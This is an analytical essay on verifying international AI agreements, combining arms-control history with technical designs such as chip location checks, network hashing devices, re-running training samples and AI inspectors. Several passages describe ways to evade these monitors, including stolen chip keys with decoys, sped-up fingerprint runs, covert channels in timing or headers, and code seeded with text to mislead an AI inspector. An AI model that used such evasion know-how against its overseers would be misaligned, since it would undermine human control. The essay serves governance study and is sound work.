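In the early 1960s the Soviet Union called reconnaissance satellites illegal and threatened to seek a United Nations resolution against them. According to *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987), Soviet delegates dropped this objection in September 1963, when there was already evidence that their country had such satellites too. Two months earlier, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered to show the Belgian foreign minister some satellite photographs. The Soviet Union apparently objected less to being observed once it had its own satellites, though Dorn adds that some Soviet leaders may also have come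 to see extreme secrecy as dangerous.

The SALT agreements relied entirely on national technical means. Each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. There were no on-site inspections and no court to hear complaints. The two governments could raise suspicions in a joint commission, but each decided for itself whether the other was complying.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty limiting missile defenses prohibited radars of that type. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two sides argued for six years, and American officials said they would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. Two equals had settled a serious violation without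 a higher authority, but the radar was too big to hide, and by 1989 the Soviet Union badly wanted better relations.

Other states had no part in this monitoring. Austria complained in 1979 that almost all states could not observe the nuclear weapons that endangered them, while the two superpowers could check each other.

### The satellite agency that the superpowers did not want

A year earlier, the French Government (1978) had proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency within the United Nations. The agency would start by interpreting pictures from states that already had satellites. It would then build ground stations to receive data from those satellites directly, and eventually launch its own.

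France gave the superpowers considerable protection. The agency could monitor an existing treaty only if all its parties agreed, and it could investigate a state only with that state's consent. The Security Council could also call for an investigation, but either superpower could veto this.

According to Dorn's summary, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981) estimated that an interpretation center would cost about $8 million to set up, at 1980 prices, and $25–30 million a year to run. Ten ground stations would add $60–80 million, and three satellites about $1 billion. The study calculated that even the full system would cost well under 1% of the world's annual arms spending.

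In December 1978 the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea, with both superpowers among the 18 abstentions. Four years later, when the Assembly asked for practical arrangements, the Soviet Union voted against and the United States abstained again.

The American reply in the United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979) gave several reasons for opposing the agency. Requiring consensus would paralyze it, but many states would not accept being outvoted on national security. Members would argue over who could see sensitive images. The cost might equal the United Nations budget. States that shared raw satellite data could reveal how good their satellites were and help others evade them.

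These difficulties are real, and any joint agency for AI would face most of them. The last one matches Sugaya and Wolitzky's point that information can help cheaters as well as enforcers. But Stansfield Turner, CIA director at the time, later gave a blunter explanation. In a passage Dorn quotes, he wrote that the United States had wanted "exclusive control" over data that countries such as France could not collect. Turner had come to think that the United States was wrong to oppose the agency.

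His account is persuasive because the French plan threatened the superpowers in few other ways. They could have refused any investigation of themselves, but they would have lost their near-monopoly on high-quality pictures once the agency had its own satellites. In its first years, though, the agency would have depended on the superpowers for those pictures. It could have checked how a superpower interpreted an image, but it could not have made a superpower hand over an image it wanted to withhold.

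France then built the SPOT satellite system with Sweden and Belgium. Dorn (1986) reported in *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* that SPOT would sell images with 10-meter resolution. The United Nations experts had thought that monitoring would require a resolution of about 3–5 meters to detect large weapon systems and 0.5 meters to describe most weapons. SPOT therefore weakened the superpowers' monopoly but did not replace their best satellites.

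### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. According to an article in War on the Rocks, no technical expert had produced either one.

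Seismology alone could not settle whether a state was secretly testing nuclear weapons. Suppose a state conducts five secret tests in a year, and inspectors who cannot distinguish them from natural tremors randomly choose which tremors to investigate. The table gives the chance that they visit the site of at least one test.

| Suspicious tremors, including the five tests | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
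|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 31% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

Better seismology that reduces the number of suspicious tremors from 100 to 20 helps more than four extra inspections do. But whether a 60% chance of being caught is enough to deter a rival depends on how much it wants the tests and how severely others would punish it, and seismographs can't measure either. If the rival would lose 10 when caught, its expected loss is 6, so it would be deterred if the tests were worth 4 to it but not if they were worth 8.

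In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year. It later lowered its demand, partly because seismology improved, but still could not reach an agreement with the Soviet Union. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

Moscow also feared that inspectors would spy, the problem at the center of Coe and Vaynman's model. The War on the Rocks article argues that AI could worsen this fear. A program that checks a data center's records for a forbidden training run might also reveal how often a company runs experiments, or where a country's computing capacity is weakest. Better analysis might therefore lead a state to allow less monitoring.

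### A network that leaves judgment to its members

In 1996, states completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. It provides for 337 monitoring facilities in 89 countries, and most of the facilities are now working. They record tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. A center in Vienna collects the data and gives every member both the raw recordings and its own analysis. Under the treaty, members make the final judgment about what an event was.

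A member that distrusts the center can therefore repeat the analysis if it has the experts. Many small states do not, but if AI could do most of a seismologist's work, a poor country could check a powerful country's accusation against the same recordings. Under SALT, AI that analyzed satellite pictures would have helped only the two states that had the pictures.

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Any government could examine the evidence, so nobody had to rely on the United States to confirm the tests.

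The countries that host the stations also operate them, so each host can switch its own stations off. After an explosion at a Russian navy test site in August 2019, several radiation stations in Russia stopped sending data for a time. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary. Russia could cut off data only from its own stations, but a state that owned every satellite in a shared system could cut off all the other members' data at once.

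The treaty has also not entered into force, because eight of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. Until the treaty enters into force, members cannot demand an on-site inspection. Many countries have shared the network's sensors and data for decades without a central judge, but they have not yet shown that they could use the data to make a member stop testing.

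### Inspectors for some states and not others

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must accept IAEA inspections of all its nuclear material, while the five choose which of their civilian facilities to open. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, the other members receive access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work toward disarmament.

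*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the result "structural domination" because inspected states have little power to contest how others use the findings. India refused to join the treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and built nuclear weapons. The treaty has nonetheless survived despite its unequal duties. Nearly every state belongs to it, and inspections have continued for more than five decades. Most members may accept the unfairness in return for assurance that their neighbors are not building bombs.

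IAEA inspectors can count fuel rods and take samples, but they have sometimes needed another state's sensors to know where to look. In 1993 the agency showed its board American satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board backed a demand for a special inspection, which the agency can seek when its other information is insufficient (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). North Korea refused and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The images evidently helped the agency, but the United States had chosen when to provide them.

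UNSCOM depended on governments even more. It borrowed much of its staff from them, and an American U-2 spy plane flew missions for it. Its inspectors found and destroyed large stocks of Iraqi weapons, which they might not have managed without this help. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system and used it to listen to the Iraqi military. According to one of these reports, this was done without UNSCOM's knowledge.

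If the reports were accurate, a state with no formal control over the inspectorate used it for purposes the Security Council had never approved. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it had also obstructed them to conceal real weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq did not let UNSCOM return. The Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission that hired its own staff.

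The inspectors were now more independent, but they had no power over the UN Security Council's strongest member. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the Council satellite images that he said were evidence of hidden weapons in Iraq. Hans Blix, the head of the new inspection commission, replied that the trucks in one set of images could just as well have been doing routine work. Despite this public challenge, the United States invaded Iraq the next month. It found no stockpiles.

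The War on the Rocks article suggests a stricter safeguard for AI agreements, in which the inspected state could verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Iraq had no such safeguard under UNSCOM. Victors seem very unlikely to grant this to a defeated state, but states negotiating as equals might insist on it.

### Who could punish

The United States proposed a much stronger system in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all atomic materials and been free to inspect every facility. States caught cheating would have faced punishment that no veto could block. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once this system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the inspectors under the Security Council, where it had a veto. Dorn recounts that each side objected to the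 other's sequence, and that the Russian word for "control" apparently meant only checking, which caused repeated confusion.

Later regimes mostly kept the veto, which in Syria affected even the identification of violators. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation to determine who was using chemical weapons there. In 2017 the investigation blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and Russia vetoed its renewal. The members of the OPCW then voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify the attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes. This got around the veto, but the loss of Syria's OPCW vote was a light penalty for gassing civilians.

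In 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored United Nations sanctions on North Korea. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries then set up their own monitoring team. Like the OPCW's members, they could restore the monitoring more easily than the Security Council's power to punish.

The rules for starting an inspection can protect a violator too. Under the test-ban treaty, 30 of 51 council members would have to approve an on-site inspection, so a suspect could avoid one if 22 members opposed it or stayed neutral. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41 council members, or 31 states, vote to stop it within 12 hours.

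On paper this gives equals a powerful tool, since a large state would need 31 votes to block an inspection, but members have not used it. A state that demanded an inspection might have to reveal its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect the other state to demand an inspection in return. Better sensors would reduce the risk of finding nothing but not the fear of retaliation.

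Powerful states sometimes punish violations without waiting for other states. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Israel had prepared the attack well in advance, so the board's finding probably did not cause it. Still, Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the agency, and the attack gave other states a reason to wonder what inspections might lead to.

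### Counting 128 agreements

Several teams have looked for patterns in a database of 128 arms control agreements compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research center at Uppsala University. One small team, whose project began at a 2026 AI safety hackathon, coded the agreements for access (the authority to inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (the work of reporting and complying). It found that access and burden rise almost together, while recourse lags behind both. It also found that agreements between two states tend to have stronger inspections and heavier duties than those among many states, which tend to offer more consultation.

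The link between access and burden is expected, since one state's right to inspect is usually another's duty to admit inspectors. The lag in recourse matters more, because a state that cannot challenge a finding has to trust whoever made it. But this lag is a correlation across agreements from very different periods, and it does not establish that monitoring concentrated power. The coding records which mechanisms an agreement contains, but not whom they are used against. The team acknowledges that the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild when coded this way, even though its duties are very unequal.

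The test-ban network is an exception to the pattern. It has more sensors than almost any other regime, and every member can use the recordings to contest an accusation. Access to raw data may protect a state better than a complaints procedure would, especially if the accuser dominates the body that hears complaints. Counting formal procedures could easily leave out this protection.

Other teams analyzed the same database at a two-day event in April 2026. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Some agreements without inspectors were still monitored, such as the interwar limits on battleships.

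*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the best predictor of who inspects is whether an agreement has two parties or more than two. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) published scores for the intensity of verification, and the three highest went to treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the ban on intermediate-range missiles (53.7). The Centre attributes this to symmetry, because both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand inspections.

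The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which has the fourth-highest score at 48.8, fits this explanation badly. Inspectors watched only Iran, which accepted them largely to escape sanctions, so strong inspections can also come from pressure on one side. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but those findings did not stop the United States from leaving the deal in 2018 and restoring its sanctions, which it could do alone.

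All these counts are biased because states sign only agreements they expect to find acceptable. The database leaves out the test ban that failed in 1963 and the inspection system for biological weapons that negotiators abandoned in 2001. A handful of well-known regimes is also too few to establish how often a design works. Krasnoyarsk is evidence that two states can resolve a violation without a judge, but the superpowers had comparable arsenals and each could have destroyed the other. The War on the Rocks article points out that a state that expects a lasting lead in AI would have much less reason to let its rivals monitor it.

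## Technical designs for verifying AI work, and whom each requires states to trust

Most of the equipment needed to check compliance with an AI agreement does not exist yet, so states can still influence who builds it, who runs it and who could tamper with it.

Three long surveys cover most of the proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper led by Mauricio Baker, describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, sensors that measure the chips' power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle catch a violation on its own. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify limits on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.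 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that most methods still need years of research, although inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology.

An inspecting state needs to check whether a developer reports its computing truthfully, whether the reported work follows the rules, whether known data centers do any unreported work, and whether there are data centers it doesn't know about. A cheater will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports but only 40% of hidden data centers, a cheater would hide a data center and have a 40% chance of being caught.

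### Finding data centers from outside

After a program searches satellite images for cooling equipment, analysts can check the suspicious buildings against permits, company documents and other evidence. The image classifier missed every site below 10 megawatts, but its sample included only four, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt limit is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

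It is hard to know how much the AI adds. The classifier's perfect record with larger sites does not show how many of them human analysts would have found, or how often it flags an ordinary building. If it examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, an inspecting state would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. AI makes the search faster, but it cannot use cooling towers to identify a data center that has none.

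Paper records have so far revealed more about AI chips than images have. The research organization Epoch AI located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large, visible facilities. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough, high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They conclude that if a state deliberately conceals its chips, nobody can rule out a hidden facility with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

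Electricity records can also help identify data centers, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night while most buildings do not. But cryptocurrency mines and cold-storage buildings have equally steady demand, and the United States alone has at least 137 mining sites. Smaller data centers are also too numerous to stand out, as there may be 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

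Any state with satellites can search for data centers itself, and others can buy commercial images if someone will sell them. Electricity records come from a utility in the inspected state, whose government could order it to falsify them. That government could also hide a data center from satellites by building it underground or underwater. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers. But few companies have built a data center underwater, so a state that hired one would create witnesses.

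### Locating a chip by signal delay

A known chip can help prove its location by replying to a landmark, which is a server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, so the limit is about 1,000 kilometers if the signal used only fiber. The 1,500-kilometer limit is safer to rely on, since a cheater might use a faster radio link for part of the route. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in Beijing, which is some 4,500 kilometers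 away. Using servers in several places narrows the area.

A slow answer is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the chip may be far away, the signal may have taken a roundabout route, or the owner may have delayed it on purpose. The owner therefore has to keep showing that the chip is close to a landmark, and the inspecting state has to treat silence or a long delay as a reason to investigate.

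Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a rudimentary version of the method already works on H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The method cannot track chips during shipping or storage, because chips must be running to respond.

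It also fails if someone steals the chip's secret key, because they could then move the chip and leave a decoy near the landmark to answer for it. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that a cheater with physical access to a chip might extract its key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope. They propose identifying each chip by its small manufacturing differences. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. Before a chip is sold, the verifier records its results for many random starting numbers. Later, the verifier asks for the result for a number it has not asked about before, so the cheater can't reuse an earlier answer.

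In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match from two runs was right every time. The result is promising, but Tee and Happel have not shown that it holds for millions of chips, or after a chip has aged, traveled or heated up.

Timing may be a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the verifier can measure only the combined computing and travel time. A cheater who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip up to 2,900 kilometers farther away by fiber. Tee and Happel recognize that a cheater might speed up the program, and say a secure version would need testing through repeated attempts to break it.

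Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a much simpler check. Officials would pick a chip's serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby embassy. This would not disrupt a data center much, since operators already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 chips). The owner could send a replica with a copied serial number, so embassy staff would have to know how to examine a chip.

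In Nvidia's version of signal delay, Nvidia makes the chips and runs the landmark servers. Another state could easily afford its own servers, but they would work only if the software on the chips responded to them. Anyone who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements. Fingerprints depend less on the manufacturer, because any state that could test the chips before sale could keep its own register of them.

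### Security features inside chips

A chip's location does not show what it is computing, but two existing security features could help do so. Secure boot prevents a chip from loading unapproved firmware. Confidential Computing lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program they have both checked, without seeing each other's data. A digital signature then shows that the result came from that program. Together, these features could let a chip issue certificates showing which code and data produced an AI model.

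Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run AI safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. That pilot was a much easier case than an agreement between rivals, because the partners were willing and had little reason to attack the chips.

Chip security features have a poor record against attackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recounts that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies. Chip companies have a commercial reason to favor speed over security, and they often cannot fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

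Some designs would let the chip enforce the rule as well as check it, by slowing down or stopping unless it regularly received a digital license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines licensing with chip tracking and limits on computing in a proposed "Compute Pause Button." Each part of the plan uses a chokepoint, a point in the chip supply chain that buyers cannot easily avoid. According to the paper, the hardware parts in particular are not all ready to use.

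Whoever issues the licenses could also refuse them in a political dispute. A 2026 dispute over joint American and Chinese control centered on who may halt chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a milder option in which the inspected state issues its own licenses from a known set of machines. The other state could see every license but could not block any.

Security features inside chips depend on a single supplier more than any other method does. The company that designs the chip normally decides which software secure boot will allow to run, and either the designer or the factory could hide a weakness in the hardware. If E buys its chips from a company in A, E has to trust that A has not compelled the company to add a backdoor. If E makes its own chips, A has the same worry about E. Transferring software approval to someone else may be technically possible, but it would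 not remove a flaw in the hardware.

### Separate devices on chips and networks

Devices outside the chip can avoid some of these problems because they can be simple and designed for security alone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and compute a hash of all the content that passes through. A hash is a short string that changes if the data changes, and in practice nobody can recover the data from it. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, while the inspected state stores the data. The inspecting state can later pick any hash and demand the matching data, which the inspected state must produce inside a protected facility.

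A cheater might try to smuggle results out in parts of the traffic that the hashes do not cover, such as the exact timing of messages or unused fields in their headers. The device therefore evens out the timing and overwrites those fields, in some cases with random numbers. The two states generate these numbers together, using a procedure that prevents either from choosing them.

The hashes travel as light through a glass splitter, which sends one copy to the inspecting state and one to the inspected state. The inspected state can therefore check that only the correct hashes are leaving, but it cannot interfere with the inspecting state's copy. The two states have to trust the splitter rather than the same processor, and a piece of glass is much easier to examine than a chip.

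Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of a forbidden computation out of the data center through the cables, but it would not stop the computation itself. The data center would still need guards or cameras to ensure that nobody carries the results out on a disk or adds another cable.

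Devices that read the traffic between individual chips would show more, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the traffic instead. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of chips, for example 128 per group, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would be fast enough for answering users' questions in text but too slow for training a large model across many groups. According to the survey, this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

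Sensors could also measure how much power the chips use. Analysts would then compare the total with the work the developer has reported, and unexplained power use would suggest unreported work. But if the measurements are accurate only to within 5%, a data center with 100,000 chips could hide work equal to the full output of 5,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts "thousands" of chips as large-scale.

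The inspecting state might build a hidden transmitter or a way to sabotage the data center into these devices, and the inspected state might feed their sensors false readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties agree on simple, public designs, watch the manufacturing together and take apart a random sample. It also suggests keeping the devices off the internet, so that nobody can send a command to thousands of them at once. No single company would have to supply them, although making and installing millions would take a lot of work.

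### Re-running samples of declared work

Hashes and power readings show that computing took place, but not that the developer described it honestly. To check the developer's description, an inspecting state can repeat some of the work. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, along with the code and data it used. The inspecting state picks a few segments of training at random, each running from one saved copy to the next. It starts from the first copy, runs the same code on the same data and checks whether the result matches the second.

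Random sampling makes this practical. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a developer has misreported 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 random ones has a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of catching at least one false record, however many records there are. If 1% are false, 320 checks give the same chance. The calculation assumes that a false record always fails the check. This is optimistic, because AI computations do not repeat perfectly and the inspecting state has to accept approximate matches. A clever cheater might fabricate records of a training run that never took place and still pass.

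The work also has to be repeated somewhere that neither side could rig. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the inspecting state supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected state guards the building, searches people as they leave and limits how much information goes out, so it can trust that its secrets stay inside. One of the main schemes from Harack and colleagues also relies on a data center that both sides have verified, along with simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says such mutually trusted computing would be difficult to achieve.

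A could repeat E's work most exactly on the same kind of chip, but it may suspect that E has hidden something in those chips. A could imitate E's chips on its own hardware, but an expert interviewed for the RAND paper warned that this could take 10,000 times as much computing. Converting the code to run on A's own chips and checking that the results roughly agree is more practical.

Two rivals, A and E, could each hold half of the security in this way, but if they ran the data center together, a third state, C, would have to trust their reports. C could ask to bring its own computers, but then E would have to let another country handle its secrets.

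### People and AI systems as inspectors

Whistleblower programs, interviews and inspections need little new technology, so states could use them first. They rely on large projects having many participants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did so. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. But the chances are not independent, because a state would pick loyal staff for a secret project and watch them closely.

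AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a violation, as it could for the ruler with 1,000 surveillance officers instead of a million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions the idea of training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A developer could remove this training, but the people who did so would know about the violation. The RAND paper also says that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but it declines to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

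Inspectors who visit a data center can count chips and read serial numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment whose defendants included an executive of the server maker Super Micro. It alleges that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels in place of servers they had already shipped to China, and that one man posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs.

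Inspecting by video is cheaper than sending people but easier to fake, since AI could generate live video of a data center that obeys the rules. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Such checks will probably become less reliable as AI video improves, and states may have to go back to sending people.

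An AI system could also be the inspector. Inside the jointly trusted data center, it could question the developer's model, read its code and follow up on anything suspicious, then report only "pass" or "fail." A human inspector could investigate just as flexibly but would leave remembering what they learned, whereas the operators could delete the AI system afterwards. A program with a fixed list of tests would also protect the developer's secrets, but it would miss anything its designers had not expected.

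Both states would have to trust the AI inspector's judgment. Whoever trained it could have taught it to approve certain models, and the developer under inspection could fill its code with text designed to mislead the inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a mutually trusted AI evaluator could be very useful but depends on favorable developments in AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's doubts about understanding the inner workings of advanced AI systems apply equally to an AI inspector. States could reduce the risk if each brought its own inspector and all the inspectors examined the same evidence.

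### Separating compliance from secrets

In the War on the Rocks article, "filterability" includes letting the inspected state check what monitors collect. Monitors should also be able to separate evidence of compliance from the state's secrets. A promise by inspectors to ignore any secrets they see would not be enough. Filterability resembles structured transparency but puts more weight on what the inspected state can check for itself.

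A satellite image is not filterable, because the photographed state cannot control what else the picture shows. Measuring signal delay is better in this respect, since it can reveal little more than a chip's approximate location. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed comes closest to the ideal, because the inspected state sees exactly what the other side receives.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if an inspector can keep asking questions. Twenty are enough to single out one possibility among a million. An inspecting state that could choose its tests freely might use the answers to learn about a model's design rather than to check its compliance. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of tests and agree on what the inspecting state may test.

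Better AI can extract more information from data that seems harmless. The War on the Rocks article warns that an analyst could combine routine compliance reports with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. The inspecting state can also store the reports and study them years later with AI systems that do not exist yet, so a state that agrees to monitoring now cannot know how much it is revealing. The article calls it conjecture that filterability could work at all against a determined state.

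Filtering also has a drawback for distributed enforcement. The test-ban network gives all members its raw recordings, so any of them can dispute an accusation. If an AI inspector reports only that E has failed, E cannot point to a mistake, and B, C and D cannot judge whether A's accusation is fair. The less evidence an inspection reveals, the more everyone has to trust whoever carried it out. As a compromise, the inspector could release only the verdict at first and let a panel from several states see the evidence if the accused state appeals.

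### Which methods every state could run

Some of these methods would let all five states check one another independently, while others would require them to rely on a company or on one another's help.

| Method | Readiness | Could every state run its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite search | Works for large, unconcealed sites | Yes, with its own satellites or purchased images |
| Signal delay | Rudimentary prototype, with Nvidia's version in development | It could run servers, but the chip maker controls the keys and software |
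| Features inside chips | Early versions on sale, probably too weak against states | No, unless chip makers share control of the approved software |
| Network devices and sensors | Mostly designs | Yes, if all parties accept the same design |
| Re-running samples | Needs a jointly trusted data center | Possible for a few states, hard for many |
| Interviews and inspections | Possible now | Yes, if the inspected state admits its staff |
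| AI inspector that reports a verdict | Proposed | Yes, if it can train a capable system or trusts one from elsewhere |

States without capable intelligence agencies could also rely on rivalry between those that have them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a third country might trust the United States to expose Chinese violations and China to expose American ones, since each would have a reason to. This would work only while the two stayed rivals. If they agreed to ignore each other's violations, the third country might never find out.

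The methods that depend on one supplier are also among the most attractive to engineers, because a feature built into every chip is hard to avoid and shows exactly what the chip is doing. Centralization makes other checks easier too. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt a design that moves all AI chips into monitored facilities, where an operator could cut the power to a whole site from one point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that if AI chips are concentrated in fewer countries, fewer governments have to cooperate. Both measures would help inspectors, but also anyone who wanted to seize the system or keep other countries from getting advanced AI.

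The RAND paper warns that verification without enough restraint could "centralize information and power." It recommends monitoring only large-scale computing, using technology that protects secrets, and requiring several parties to approve any use of a device that can punish as well as observe. If three of five states had to agree before anyone could halt a chip, A could not do it alone. But the rule would have to be built into the chips, and if a company in A wrote their software, the other four states would need to inspect every update.

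## How owners of networks, satellites and chip supply have used their position

Governments have used privately built networks to watch and punish other states. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain that a company wanting to reach many others usually joins the network most of them already use, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A state with power over a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

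A state can use a hub to watch others or exclude them only if they cannot easily avoid the hub and the state has physical or legal control over it. Watching also requires the authority to make the hub hand over records, and excluding requires the authority to make it refuse customers. If the hub falls under several governments, they may have to agree before it excludes anyone. The theory does not fit the oil market, because buyers can choose among many sellers.

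### Watching and excluding through SWIFT

Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions and had become a possible chokepoint itself.

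In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena, and SWIFT gave in. It was in a weak position to refuse because it kept a copy of all its data in Virginia. Newspapers revealed the secret program in 2006. Some European politicians objected on privacy grounds, but the main European governments quietly accepted the program as long as the United States shared what it learned.

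The chokepoint effect came later. In 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The European Union then banned SWIFT from serving them, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Iran made reconnection a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

Farrell and Newman think that neither the United States nor the European Union could easily have cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT alone. The events of 2018 suggest that the United States needed less help than Farrell and Newman thought. It left the nuclear deal and threatened new restrictions, and the European Union objected. SWIFT disconnected major Iranian banks anyway, saying publicly that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system.

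The United States used its position on the internet mostly for surveillance. It could compel American technology companies to hand over records about foreigners, but it had few legal means of making them cut off other states, and it benefited from an open internet.

Two cases are too few to show how often this works, and Farrell and Newman chose networks that were already very centralized. But the SWIFT case shows a risk for any joint agency that would pool monitoring data. SWIFT's members owned and governed it together, yet one government read its records for years without most of them knowing. Joint ownership might not protect the five states either if they stored their satellite images in A.

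### Withholding satellite images

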